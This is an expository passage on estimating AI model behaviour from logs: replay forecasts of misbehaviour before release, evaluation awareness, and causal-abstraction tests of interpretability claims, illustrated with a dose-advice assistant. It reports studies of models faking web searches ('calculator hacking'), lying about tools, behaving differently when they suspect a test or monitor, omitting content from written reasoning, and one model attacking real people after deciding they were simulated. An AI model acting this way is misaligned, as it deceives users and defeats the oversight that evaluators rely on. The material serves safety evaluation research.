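| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

So the log helped with 20 experimental ratings, but not with 200. These differences are small, and even the experiment-only method, which ignores logged ratings, varied by 0.0030 between the two log sizes, so some of the log's apparent advantage could be noise. CVCI was the most dependable method across 48 settings. It fitted one model to both sources and used the experimental ratings to set the log's weight. When the researchers changed the reward so that only nearly perfect summaries counted, the experiment-only method had lower average regret than CVCI (0.0376 against 0.0423).

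The coding test used real software issues and one saved patch from each of several AI agents, with 2,000 logged and 100 experimental ratings. One method used the log only to learn a compact description of each patch, then learned to score patches from the experiment. The description kept information about a patch's tidiness but little about whether it fixed the problem. When the reward depended on things like a patch's size and focus, this method had 0.0039 less regret than the better of two methods that used logged ratings directly. It had 0.0415 more regret when the reward gave full weight to whether the patch fixed the problem.

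These tests compare ways of reducing error. Because the researchers built the logs and experiments themselves, the tests can't show whether the five assumptions hold in a real service. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised trial before any deployment decision.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

If the outcome is a property of the answer itself, replay doesn't need user ratings. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this to forecast how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave. Their method works as follows:

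1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, and use its count for each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

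The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from the API and the coding tool Codex. The forecasts therefore cover only this filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic.

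The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tools. For nine of them, they could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the usual tests in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where they found no violations in any model and so predicted no change. A test that always scores zero can't reveal a change, which is a real weakness, but these three misses also mean that the gap between the two methods rests on few cases.

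Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others. Any method that gets the rough order right will score well, including one that repeats last month's figures.

Williams and colleagues compared their replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It also did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the researchers reasonably argue that large changes matter most. But choosing categories this way selects on the outcome. The baseline is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories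 those will be.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the team changed them after the model's release. It registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then replaced them in April after improving its method, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It later corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had made replay look better. Replay still beat the usual tests at estimating rates (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as a confirmed prediction.

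### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

Replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits the error in two:

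```
forecast       GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations       GPT-5.4 on its own conversations
---------  =  ------------------------------------  ×  ----------------------------------
real rate      GPT-5.4 on its own conversations         real rate
```

The first fraction on the right is the prefix error, which arises because people talk to a new model differently or because the old model wrote the earlier answers. The second is the environment error, which arises because the replay doesn't reproduce the live service. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment alone must account for a factor of at least eight.

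Assumption A2 failed. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate answers and the live version, which they have since fixed. It's encouraging that engineers can repair the source of the largest errors, but the failure also shows that a detail outside the visible conversation can ruin a forecast of one behaviour while leaving most others roughly right. The dose company could find such a problem before a release by replaying its current version on its own log.

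Prefix error could matter more if a new model attracts different uses. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts and other settings may explain part of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, which would probably also help the dose company if its users' questions change with the season.

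The method found a behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search discovered it when they replayed older conversations through that model. This is only one success with a fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages. If the dose company replayed 10,000 conversations and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

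### Tools that change and logs that outsiders can use

Replaying an agent, a model that acts through tools, is harder because the tools may return different results than in the original run, for example if a web page has changed or a file has moved. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then judged which session in each pair was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which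 is close to the rate expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still be able to distinguish them.

The dose assistant would need something similar if it looked up doses in a drug database. The easiest solution is to save what the database returned and reuse it whenever the new model makes the same query. If the new model looks up a different drug, the engineer needs a copy of the database from the day of the original query.

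Researchers outside a company rarely have its logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with real rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

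Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models, but errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks than for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they give a model few chances to lie about a tool.

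Public logs allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether this is because the WildChat prompts reveal serious risks or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary mistakes. They repeated the test with a different judge in case the first favoured OpenAI's models, and got almost the same ranking. But the second judge was also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same bias.

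### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model treats a replayed conversation as it would a live one. If something in the replay suggests that it is a test, the model may behave differently, in which case A2 fails even if the engineer reproduced the logged input exactly.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and say which came from evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. GPT-5.2 also rarely mentioned being tested in its written reasoning, whether the conversation was real or replayed. This is good evidence that replay looks more natural than a typical test. The evidence that the model behaves identically in real and replayed conversations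 is weaker, because similar rates of suspicion don't guarantee similar answers and newer models may notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well once it recognised a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) described a later study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

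The models' guesses about the test may explain this. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because the latter took the warning itself for an attack. This comparison is observational, since nobody assigned the guesses at random, and the tests only roughly matched the real sessions. Even so, an analyst can't assume that test results are too optimistic and adjust them downwards.

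The problem may be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, and that recent models are better at leaving chosen content out of their written reasoning when told to. Researchers often measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested by reading this reasoning, so in a replay they could miss suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

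Counting how often a model suspects a test doesn't show how suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the behaviour changed. Editing the prompt is one way to measure the change. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten models the same rule and varied whether a cue suggested that someone would monitor the answers. The share of answers that followed the rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The dose company could add a similar cue to half of its replays. If the dose rate hardly changes, suspicion is less of a worry, though a model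 might react differently to a clue it noticed for itself.

A model can also suspect a test during real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. When they re-created the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model says it believes that nothing is real. An analyst replaying logged inputs therefore shouldn't discard every answer in which the model mentions a test, because the live service may produce some of those answers too.

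### Choosing between replay, edited prompts and random assignment

The choice depends mainly on whether the question is about the answer or about the user.

| Question | Method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the new version give a dose for the questions people ask now? | Replay logged contexts with the new version | The replay differs from the live service, or the log lacks some contexts |
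| Does stating a credential change the answer? | Replay each context with and without it | The edit changes something else as well |
| Does the new version satisfy more users? | Assign versions to users at random | There are too few users, or only some report an outcome |
| Which version is better for each kind of question? | Score answers in a small experiment and generate them by replay | Users react to something other than the text, such as speed |
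| Will people ask different questions once the version changes? | Assign versions at random for several weeks | Users switch accounts or share answers |

Replaying the current version on its own log is a sensible first step, because a mismatch there would undermine every later replay. If the replayed outputs match the logged ones, the company can replay the new version, then test particular causes by editing prompts in ways for which the remaining causal models predict different answers. These steps expose no users to the new version, which matters when a wrong dose could hurt someone.

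Random assignment takes more effort than replay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 55% to 60%, the company needs about 1,600 users on each version. It should reserve random assignment for versions that did well in replay and for questions it can't answer with replay. The company can't assign jobs to users, but it could randomly choose half of the users who state a credential and remove the statement before the input reaches the network. Comparing the two groups would show how the stated credential affects the whole service, including what users do next.

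The company should record each assignment when the user arrives, before any filter acts, and count everyone it assigned, including users whose questions a filter blocked. It also needs an outcome it can observe for all of them. If few people click a rating button, and the new version changes who clicks, comparing ratings brings back the selection problem that randomisation was supposed to avoid. Whether a user asks the same question again within a day is a cruder measure of satisfaction, but the company can check it for everyone.

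## Testing internal causal structure with causal abstraction

Replays and experiments show how the assistant's answers change when a message changes, but networks that answer identically can work differently inside. A company that wants to edit its network may need to know how the network handles credentials internally. If the company has the weights, it can run the network and change the internal state, H, partway through.

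Finding information about the user in H isn't enough to show that the model uses it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that do some of their reasoning in internal states instead of written text. Earlier researchers had decoded from these states what looked like a search through several paths of a graph. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison model that lacked the feedback loop supposedly responsible for it. When they removed the internal reasoning states from one model, Coconut, its accuracy barely changed on the graph task (98.0% to 97.8%) but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Coconut therefore didn't need those states to solve the graph task, even though the search pattern was easy to decode from them.

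### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple causal model and a detailed system, in which interventions on the simple model match corresponding interventions on the system. To check it, an analyst compares two routes. One is to change the network, let it run, and translate the result into the simple model's terms. The other is to translate the change first and then make it in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same result:

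```
translate(result of changing the network)
    =  result of making the translated change in the simple model
```

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) defines a version of this requirement, called an exact transformation, and illustrates its failure with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it was harmful. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL and a diet that adds 10 units of HDL both translate to "raise total cholesterol by 10", so a model that includes only total cholesterol makes the same prediction for both diets and must be wrong about at least one.

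The dose company could make the same mistake with a variable called "sounds professional" that adds up credentials and clinical abbreviations. If the network responds only to credentials, adding a credential and adding an abbreviation will affect the answer differently, even though both raise the variable by the same amount.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that the definition of exact transformations is too permissive. One model can count as an exact transformation of another despite important differences between them, if somebody chooses the right probabilities for the background conditions or a convenient way of pairing up their interventions. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The one they expect to be most useful, constructive abstraction, requires that each variable in the simple model correspond to its own separate group of variables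 in the detailed one, and that the match hold for every intervention on the simple model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended these stricter definitions to models that match imperfectly.

Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network is the detailed model, with neurons as its variables, and the simple model is a person's guess about the algorithm the network follows.

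### Swapping one internal value

Suppose the dose company guesses that the network gives each question a danger score, D, from 0 to 10, and sets a variable, C, to 1 if the user is a clinician and 0 otherwise. Under this guess, the network then gives a dose if D − 2C is at most 5 and otherwise refers the user to a doctor.

An interchange intervention tests this by replacing an internal state during one run of the network with the state from a run on another input. The input whose run receives the new state is the base, and the other is the source. An engineer who thinks that a certain group of neurons stores C would proceed as follows:

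1. Pick a base message. Here it states no credential and has a danger score of 6. Since 6 is above 5, the network should refer the user to a doctor.
2. Pick a source message. Here a nurse asks a question with a danger score of 9. Since 9 − 2 = 7, the network should refer her too.
3. Run the network on the source and save the values of the chosen neurons.
4. Run it on the base, overwrite those neurons with the saved values, and let the rest of the computation continue.
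5. Make the same swap in the simple model. C is now 1, from the source, and D is still 6, from the base. Since 6 − 2 = 4, the simple model predicts a dose.
6. Compare the two results.

The network refers the user in both ordinary runs, so if it gives a dose after the swap, that is good evidence that those neurons carry the user's status separately from the danger of the question. If the neurons carried the danger score instead, the swap would raise it to 9 and the user would still get a referral. The engineer usually compares the prediction with the network's most probable answer, so that random sampling doesn't affect the result.

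Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. A score of 1 on all possible input pairs means the network's output matches the prediction after every such intervention. Engineers can rarely test every pair, so they normally report the score on a sample.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes this test from ablation, which tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by removing it and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Copying the component's state into another run instead tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that causal abstraction also assumes that the correspondence between neurons and variables still holds during an intervention. In the dose example, this assumption would fail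 if the swapped-in values meant "clinician" in the nurse's conversation but something else in the base conversation.

### Learning where the variable is stored

A network may spread C over thousands of neurons that also carry other information, so that no group of neurons contains C and nothing else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions instead, which are weighted combinations of neurons. It then swaps only the part of the state that lies along those directions. For a single direction q, scaled to length 1, the swap is:

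```
new state  =  base state  +  (q · source state  −  q · base state) × q
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose H has two neurons and the direction for C is q = (0.6, 0.8). The base state is (2, 1), so its value along q is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The source state is (1, 8), with a value of 7. The swap adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base state and gives (5, 5). The new state has the source's value along q and is otherwise the same as the base, though neither neuron has the value it had in either run. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for several directions at once.

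DAS learns the directions from pairs of inputs. For each pair, the simple model determines the answer that the network should give after the swap. The software makes the swap, measures the probability the network assigns to that answer, and adjusts the directions to increase it. The network's weights don't change. The engineer then measures accuracy on pairs that weren't used to learn the directions.

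The search is efficient, but its result depends on the pairs. Suppose the company draws them from the log in which everyone who states a credential also uses clinical vocabulary, and each pair has a source with both features and a base with neither. If DAS finds a direction that stores "uses clinical vocabulary", swapping it will produce every answer that the simple model predicts for C. The accuracy could be perfect, even on new pairs from the same log, while the label on the variable is wrong. As before, distinguishing the two features requires a nurse's message in plain English.

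### How the choice of test pairs changes the score

Suppose the company tests its guess on 100 pairs, 60 with ordinary base questions and 40 with dangerous ones. The network's answer matches the prediction for all 60 ordinary pairs and for 20 of the dangerous ones, so the accuracy is 80/100 = 0.80.

Now suppose the pairs come from a log whose filter keeps a random half of the dangerous conversations. Each dangerous pair consists of two dangerous conversations and is usable only if both are kept, so on average only a quarter of the dangerous pairs remain.

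| Pairs | Before filtering | Matching | After filtering | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dangerous | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 80 (0.80) | 70 | 65 (0.93) |

The score rises from 0.80 to 0.93, although the network, the simple model and the match rate for each kind of question are unchanged. If the company knows the original mix, it can correct the score by weighting the match rates by that mix (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%), but this doesn't restore precision. The 95% confidence interval for the match rate on dangerous pairs runs from about 34% to 66% with 20 matches in 40 pairs, and widens to about 19% to 81% with 5 in 10.

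Weighting by topic also fails if survival is related to matching. If 8 of the 10 surviving dangerous pairs had matched, the weighted score would be 0.92. If 5 of the survivors matched and we know nothing about the other 30 pairs, the score could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95.

A bigger problem with this example is that 0.80 may be no evidence for the company's guess. An ordinary question has a danger score of 5 or less, so the simple model predicts a dose whether or not the user is a clinician, and swapping C should change nothing. Suppose the simple model also predicts no change for 20 of the dangerous pairs. If the engineer picked neurons that the network ignores, no swap would change the answer, which would match the prediction in 80 of the 100 pairs. The useful figure is the accuracy on the 20 pairs for which the simple model predicts a different answer, and here it would be zero.

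Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found this kind of false match in real networks. They trained the language model GPT-2 small to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, and looked for where it stores the final answer. One location scored 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which pairs matched, the good matches were mostly cases where "A and B" was false. In those cases the final answer is the same as C, so a location that stores only C looks as if it stores the answer.

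They also tested a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to store the main language of a city. Its overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are easy to get, because swapping London's language for Chicago's shouldn't change anything. But an analyst whose sample happened to contain only English-speaking cities would have reported an excellent score.

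Li and colleagues recommend building a graph that joins two inputs if swaps in both directions match, then looking for large groups in which nearly all the inputs are joined to each other. An analyst can then look for what the inputs in each group have in common. On a task where Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to recall who did what from a list of ten, this method showed that a hypothesis about list positions worked near the ends of the list and failed in the middle. The procedure starts by discarding inputs that the model gets wrong, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation. This is reasonable, but it selects on the output, so the resulting claim covers only questions that the model answers correctly.

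Interchange accuracy depends on the kind of swap as well as the kind of input, so a pair of networks has no single true accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats it as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. One experiment compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of the 256 units had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

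Asiaee also shows how to search for failures without biasing the score. The analyst can test more of the pairs that look likely to fail, as long as they weight each result by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability of being tested. If at least 70% of the tests come from the stated distribution, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which avoids the very large weights that cause problems in filtered logs. The analyst can calculate these weights because they chose the testing probabilities, which a log with an unknown filter doesn't provide. Asiaee says the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the simple model captures the right causal structure.

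### Many perfect explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score on every possible pair. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

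They searched in two ways. First, they started from the network and looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that produce the right outputs on their own. They found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activity, and found an average of 535.8 complete labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Second, they started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could store each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, even after leaving out nested versions of the same mapping.

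The 159 mappings are the more troubling result for causal abstraction because each had an interchange accuracy of 1, whereas the labellings only had to fit the neurons' activity in ordinary runs. But the mappings don't represent 159 different algorithms, since Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. That difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to edit the network, but perhaps not to a manager who wanted to know whether it uses credentials.

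As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

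These are all tiny networks or parts of networks, and a language model may be different. This is hard to check because nobody can list every candidate explanation of a large model. But the problem got worse with scale over the range that Méloux and colleagues could test, so the burden of proof is probably on anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models.

### When the translation does the work

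DAS normally uses a linear map, which can rotate the network's state but can't bend it. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
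- Different inputs always produce different internal states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The result holds because a flexible enough map can do the computing itself. By the second assumption, the internal state still contains the whole message, so the map can compute C from the message, whether or not the network does, and put the result in a slot labelled "user is a clinician". After a swap, the map has to turn the edited slots back into a state of the network. Most edited combinations correspond to no real input, so the map can send them to a state that produces the answer the simple model predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state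 exists, so the two routes agree.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or different in both. With flexible maps, they reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. They also tested the Pythia family of language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Only the two larger of the four models tested learned this task, yet Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect maps for all four before any training. The experiments therefore go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

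The flexible maps sometimes failed. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that wasn't powerful enough. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that captured how the network distinguishes the two people should have worked on new names, so this one had probably memorised something about the training names.

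A high score from a flexible map is therefore almost no evidence by itself that the dose company's model represents "user is a clinician". Such a map might also find that variable in a network that has never processed a sentence about medicine.

### Narrowing the list of explanations

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress on the task and approached 100% only once training was complete, as one would hope if the method detects something the model has learned. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information along straight directions, and there is good evidence that they store some things in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may do some of the computing. And Méloux and colleagues found their 159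 mappings without using flexible nonlinear maps, so linearity wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation.

Running controls is more useful than arguing about the right kind of map. The company can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is about as high, it comes from the map and not from anything the network learned. The company can also train the map on "I'm a nurse" and test it on "ICU RN here". Both controls can expose a bad explanation with little effort, though neither proves that an explanation is correct.

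Another reply is to study networks that perform more than one task. A network with many tasks has less spare capacity, so it might have fewer redundant ways of doing each. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of operations rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but most of the networks in the experiment still had many explanations.

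Stricter tests might also help. Méloux and colleagues note that interchange accuracy is weaker than the causal abstraction that inspired it, because full causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those of the parts it leaves out. An analyst who says that only one group of neurons matters should therefore check that changing the others does not affect the answer. This check is worthwhile because a network may behave like the digit-audit networks, which ignored one internal value and read ink by a separate route.

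Another option is to test only whether two networks work alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents an algorithm that makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the internal states of one set of variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other set. The score is near 1 if the two sets are indistinguishable. In a test with six known algorithms for checking a list of numbers, four based on sorting and two on counting, the average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. The dose company could use something like this to check whether a new version of the assistant handles credentials the same way as the old one, before relying on tests of the old version. It would first need to know which parts of each network it can alter without affecting the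 task.

The most radical reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two explanations both let engineers predict and control what the network does, a company can use either. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and compare such explanations to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also recount a dispute over swaps that may activate dormant pathways, parts of a network that ordinary inputs leave unused. Defenders of DAS replied partly that its explanations still allow prediction and control. This reply is weaker for an edit that nobody has tried, because two explanations that agreed on every earlier test may predict different results.

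### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If prediction is the standard, an explanation should help predict a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find the explanation. Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits, and earlier research had identified the internal values it uses to decide. Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency format, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

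Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the relevant internal value from the AI model's run on a new question into its runs on familiar questions that it answered correctly. If the answers then change as the simple causal model predicts, the AI model probably computed that value properly, and its answer to the new question is more likely to be correct.

They compared counterfactual simulation with a classifier that reads the model's state at the end of the prompt and learns from examples of right and wrong answers. On familiar price questions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes across the five tasks, and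 its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

This is good evidence that causal features are worth finding, but their advantage depends on having a decent simple model of the network. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, the network's own confidence predicted errors slightly better than the causal features did (0.81 against 0.79). Those questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format, so the simple model left out most of what the network has to do to answer them. Some values in early layers also had high interchange accuracy but predicted errors poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

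The dose company could use the method when nurses start writing in a new language. It would copy the supposed "user is a clinician" value from the new messages into familiar questions. If the answers no longer change as predicted, the company shouldn't assume that its explanation holds for the new messages. If two explanations have equal interchange accuracy, the company could prefer the one that better predicts errors on unfamiliar questions.

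### Why a filtered log stays filtered

With the weights, the company can run messages that users never send and change internal states that no message changes separately. It can find out whether the network responds to credentials or to vocabulary. It can also reject any explanation that predicts the wrong result for a swap, though several explanations may still predict every result correctly.

Causal abstraction can't recover conversations missing from the log. Suppose an engineer understood the network perfectly and knew that a credential raises the dose rate by 20 points for dangerous questions and has no effect on ordinary ones. The average effect would still depend on the share of questions that are dangerous, which the weights don't contain. With the true share of 18%, the average effect is 3.6 points. In a log that keeps every dangerous question and a tenth of the rest, the share is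 69% and the average effect is 13.7 points.

An abstraction tested only on logged pairs describes only the cases that passed the filter, as does a model produced by the conditioning operation. The engineer can check whether the explanation covers dangerous questions at all by writing new ones to replace those the filter deleted. But the engineer would be guessing how users word such questions, and could weight the results correctly only if the company had counted the questions before the filter acted.

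## Judging a causal claim made from logs

Suppose a reviewer at the dose company receives an analysis concluding that stating a clinical credential makes the network more likely to give a dose. The analyst supports this with a statistical model that predicts the logged answers well, a high interchange intervention accuracy, and an experiment in which changing part of the network's internal state changed the answer. The conclusion could be wrong even if all three results are accurate.

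### Why good results don't identify a mechanism

The credential and vocabulary rules can fit the same log equally well, and incompatible explanations of one network can all have perfect interchange accuracy. So neither a good fit nor high interchange accuracy is enough to identify the mechanism.

Some methods find explanations even where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In the 2025 paper's own example, a simple classifier trained on the internal states of BERT, a language model, with random weights could tell positive film reviews from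 negative ones better than chance, although the model had learned nothing.

A successful intervention is stronger evidence, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the component is necessary, or that no other component would have the same effect. A failed intervention is also ambiguous. If the assistant's network reads credentials by two separate routes, removing only one may leave the dose rate at 50%, and an engineer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that that route did nothing.

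*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems a reviewer could look for. The estimate may be noisy, even the best available explanation may fit badly, several explanations may fit equally well, or the analyst may have measured something other than what the claim is about.

### An audit of interpretability papers

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether researchers who explain neural networks by their internal parts state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One person coded ten papers from the field's main branches on four points: the kind of claim in the abstract, whether the main text states the identification assumptions, whether the paper includes a test that could refute those assumptions, and whether it offers a performance score as causal support instead of stating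 them.

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None had a test that could refute an assumption, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a score in place of stated assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two kept scores and assumptions separate, and the main contribution of each was to show how such scores can fail.

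Two people then coded 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. Neither recorded a dedicated section in any of them. This is weak evidence that the sections are missing, because an abstract can't show whether the main text has one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders didn't read the full papers, but they still call the absence of these sections their robust finding. The ten-paper audit is better evidence for it, though it's small and had a single coder.

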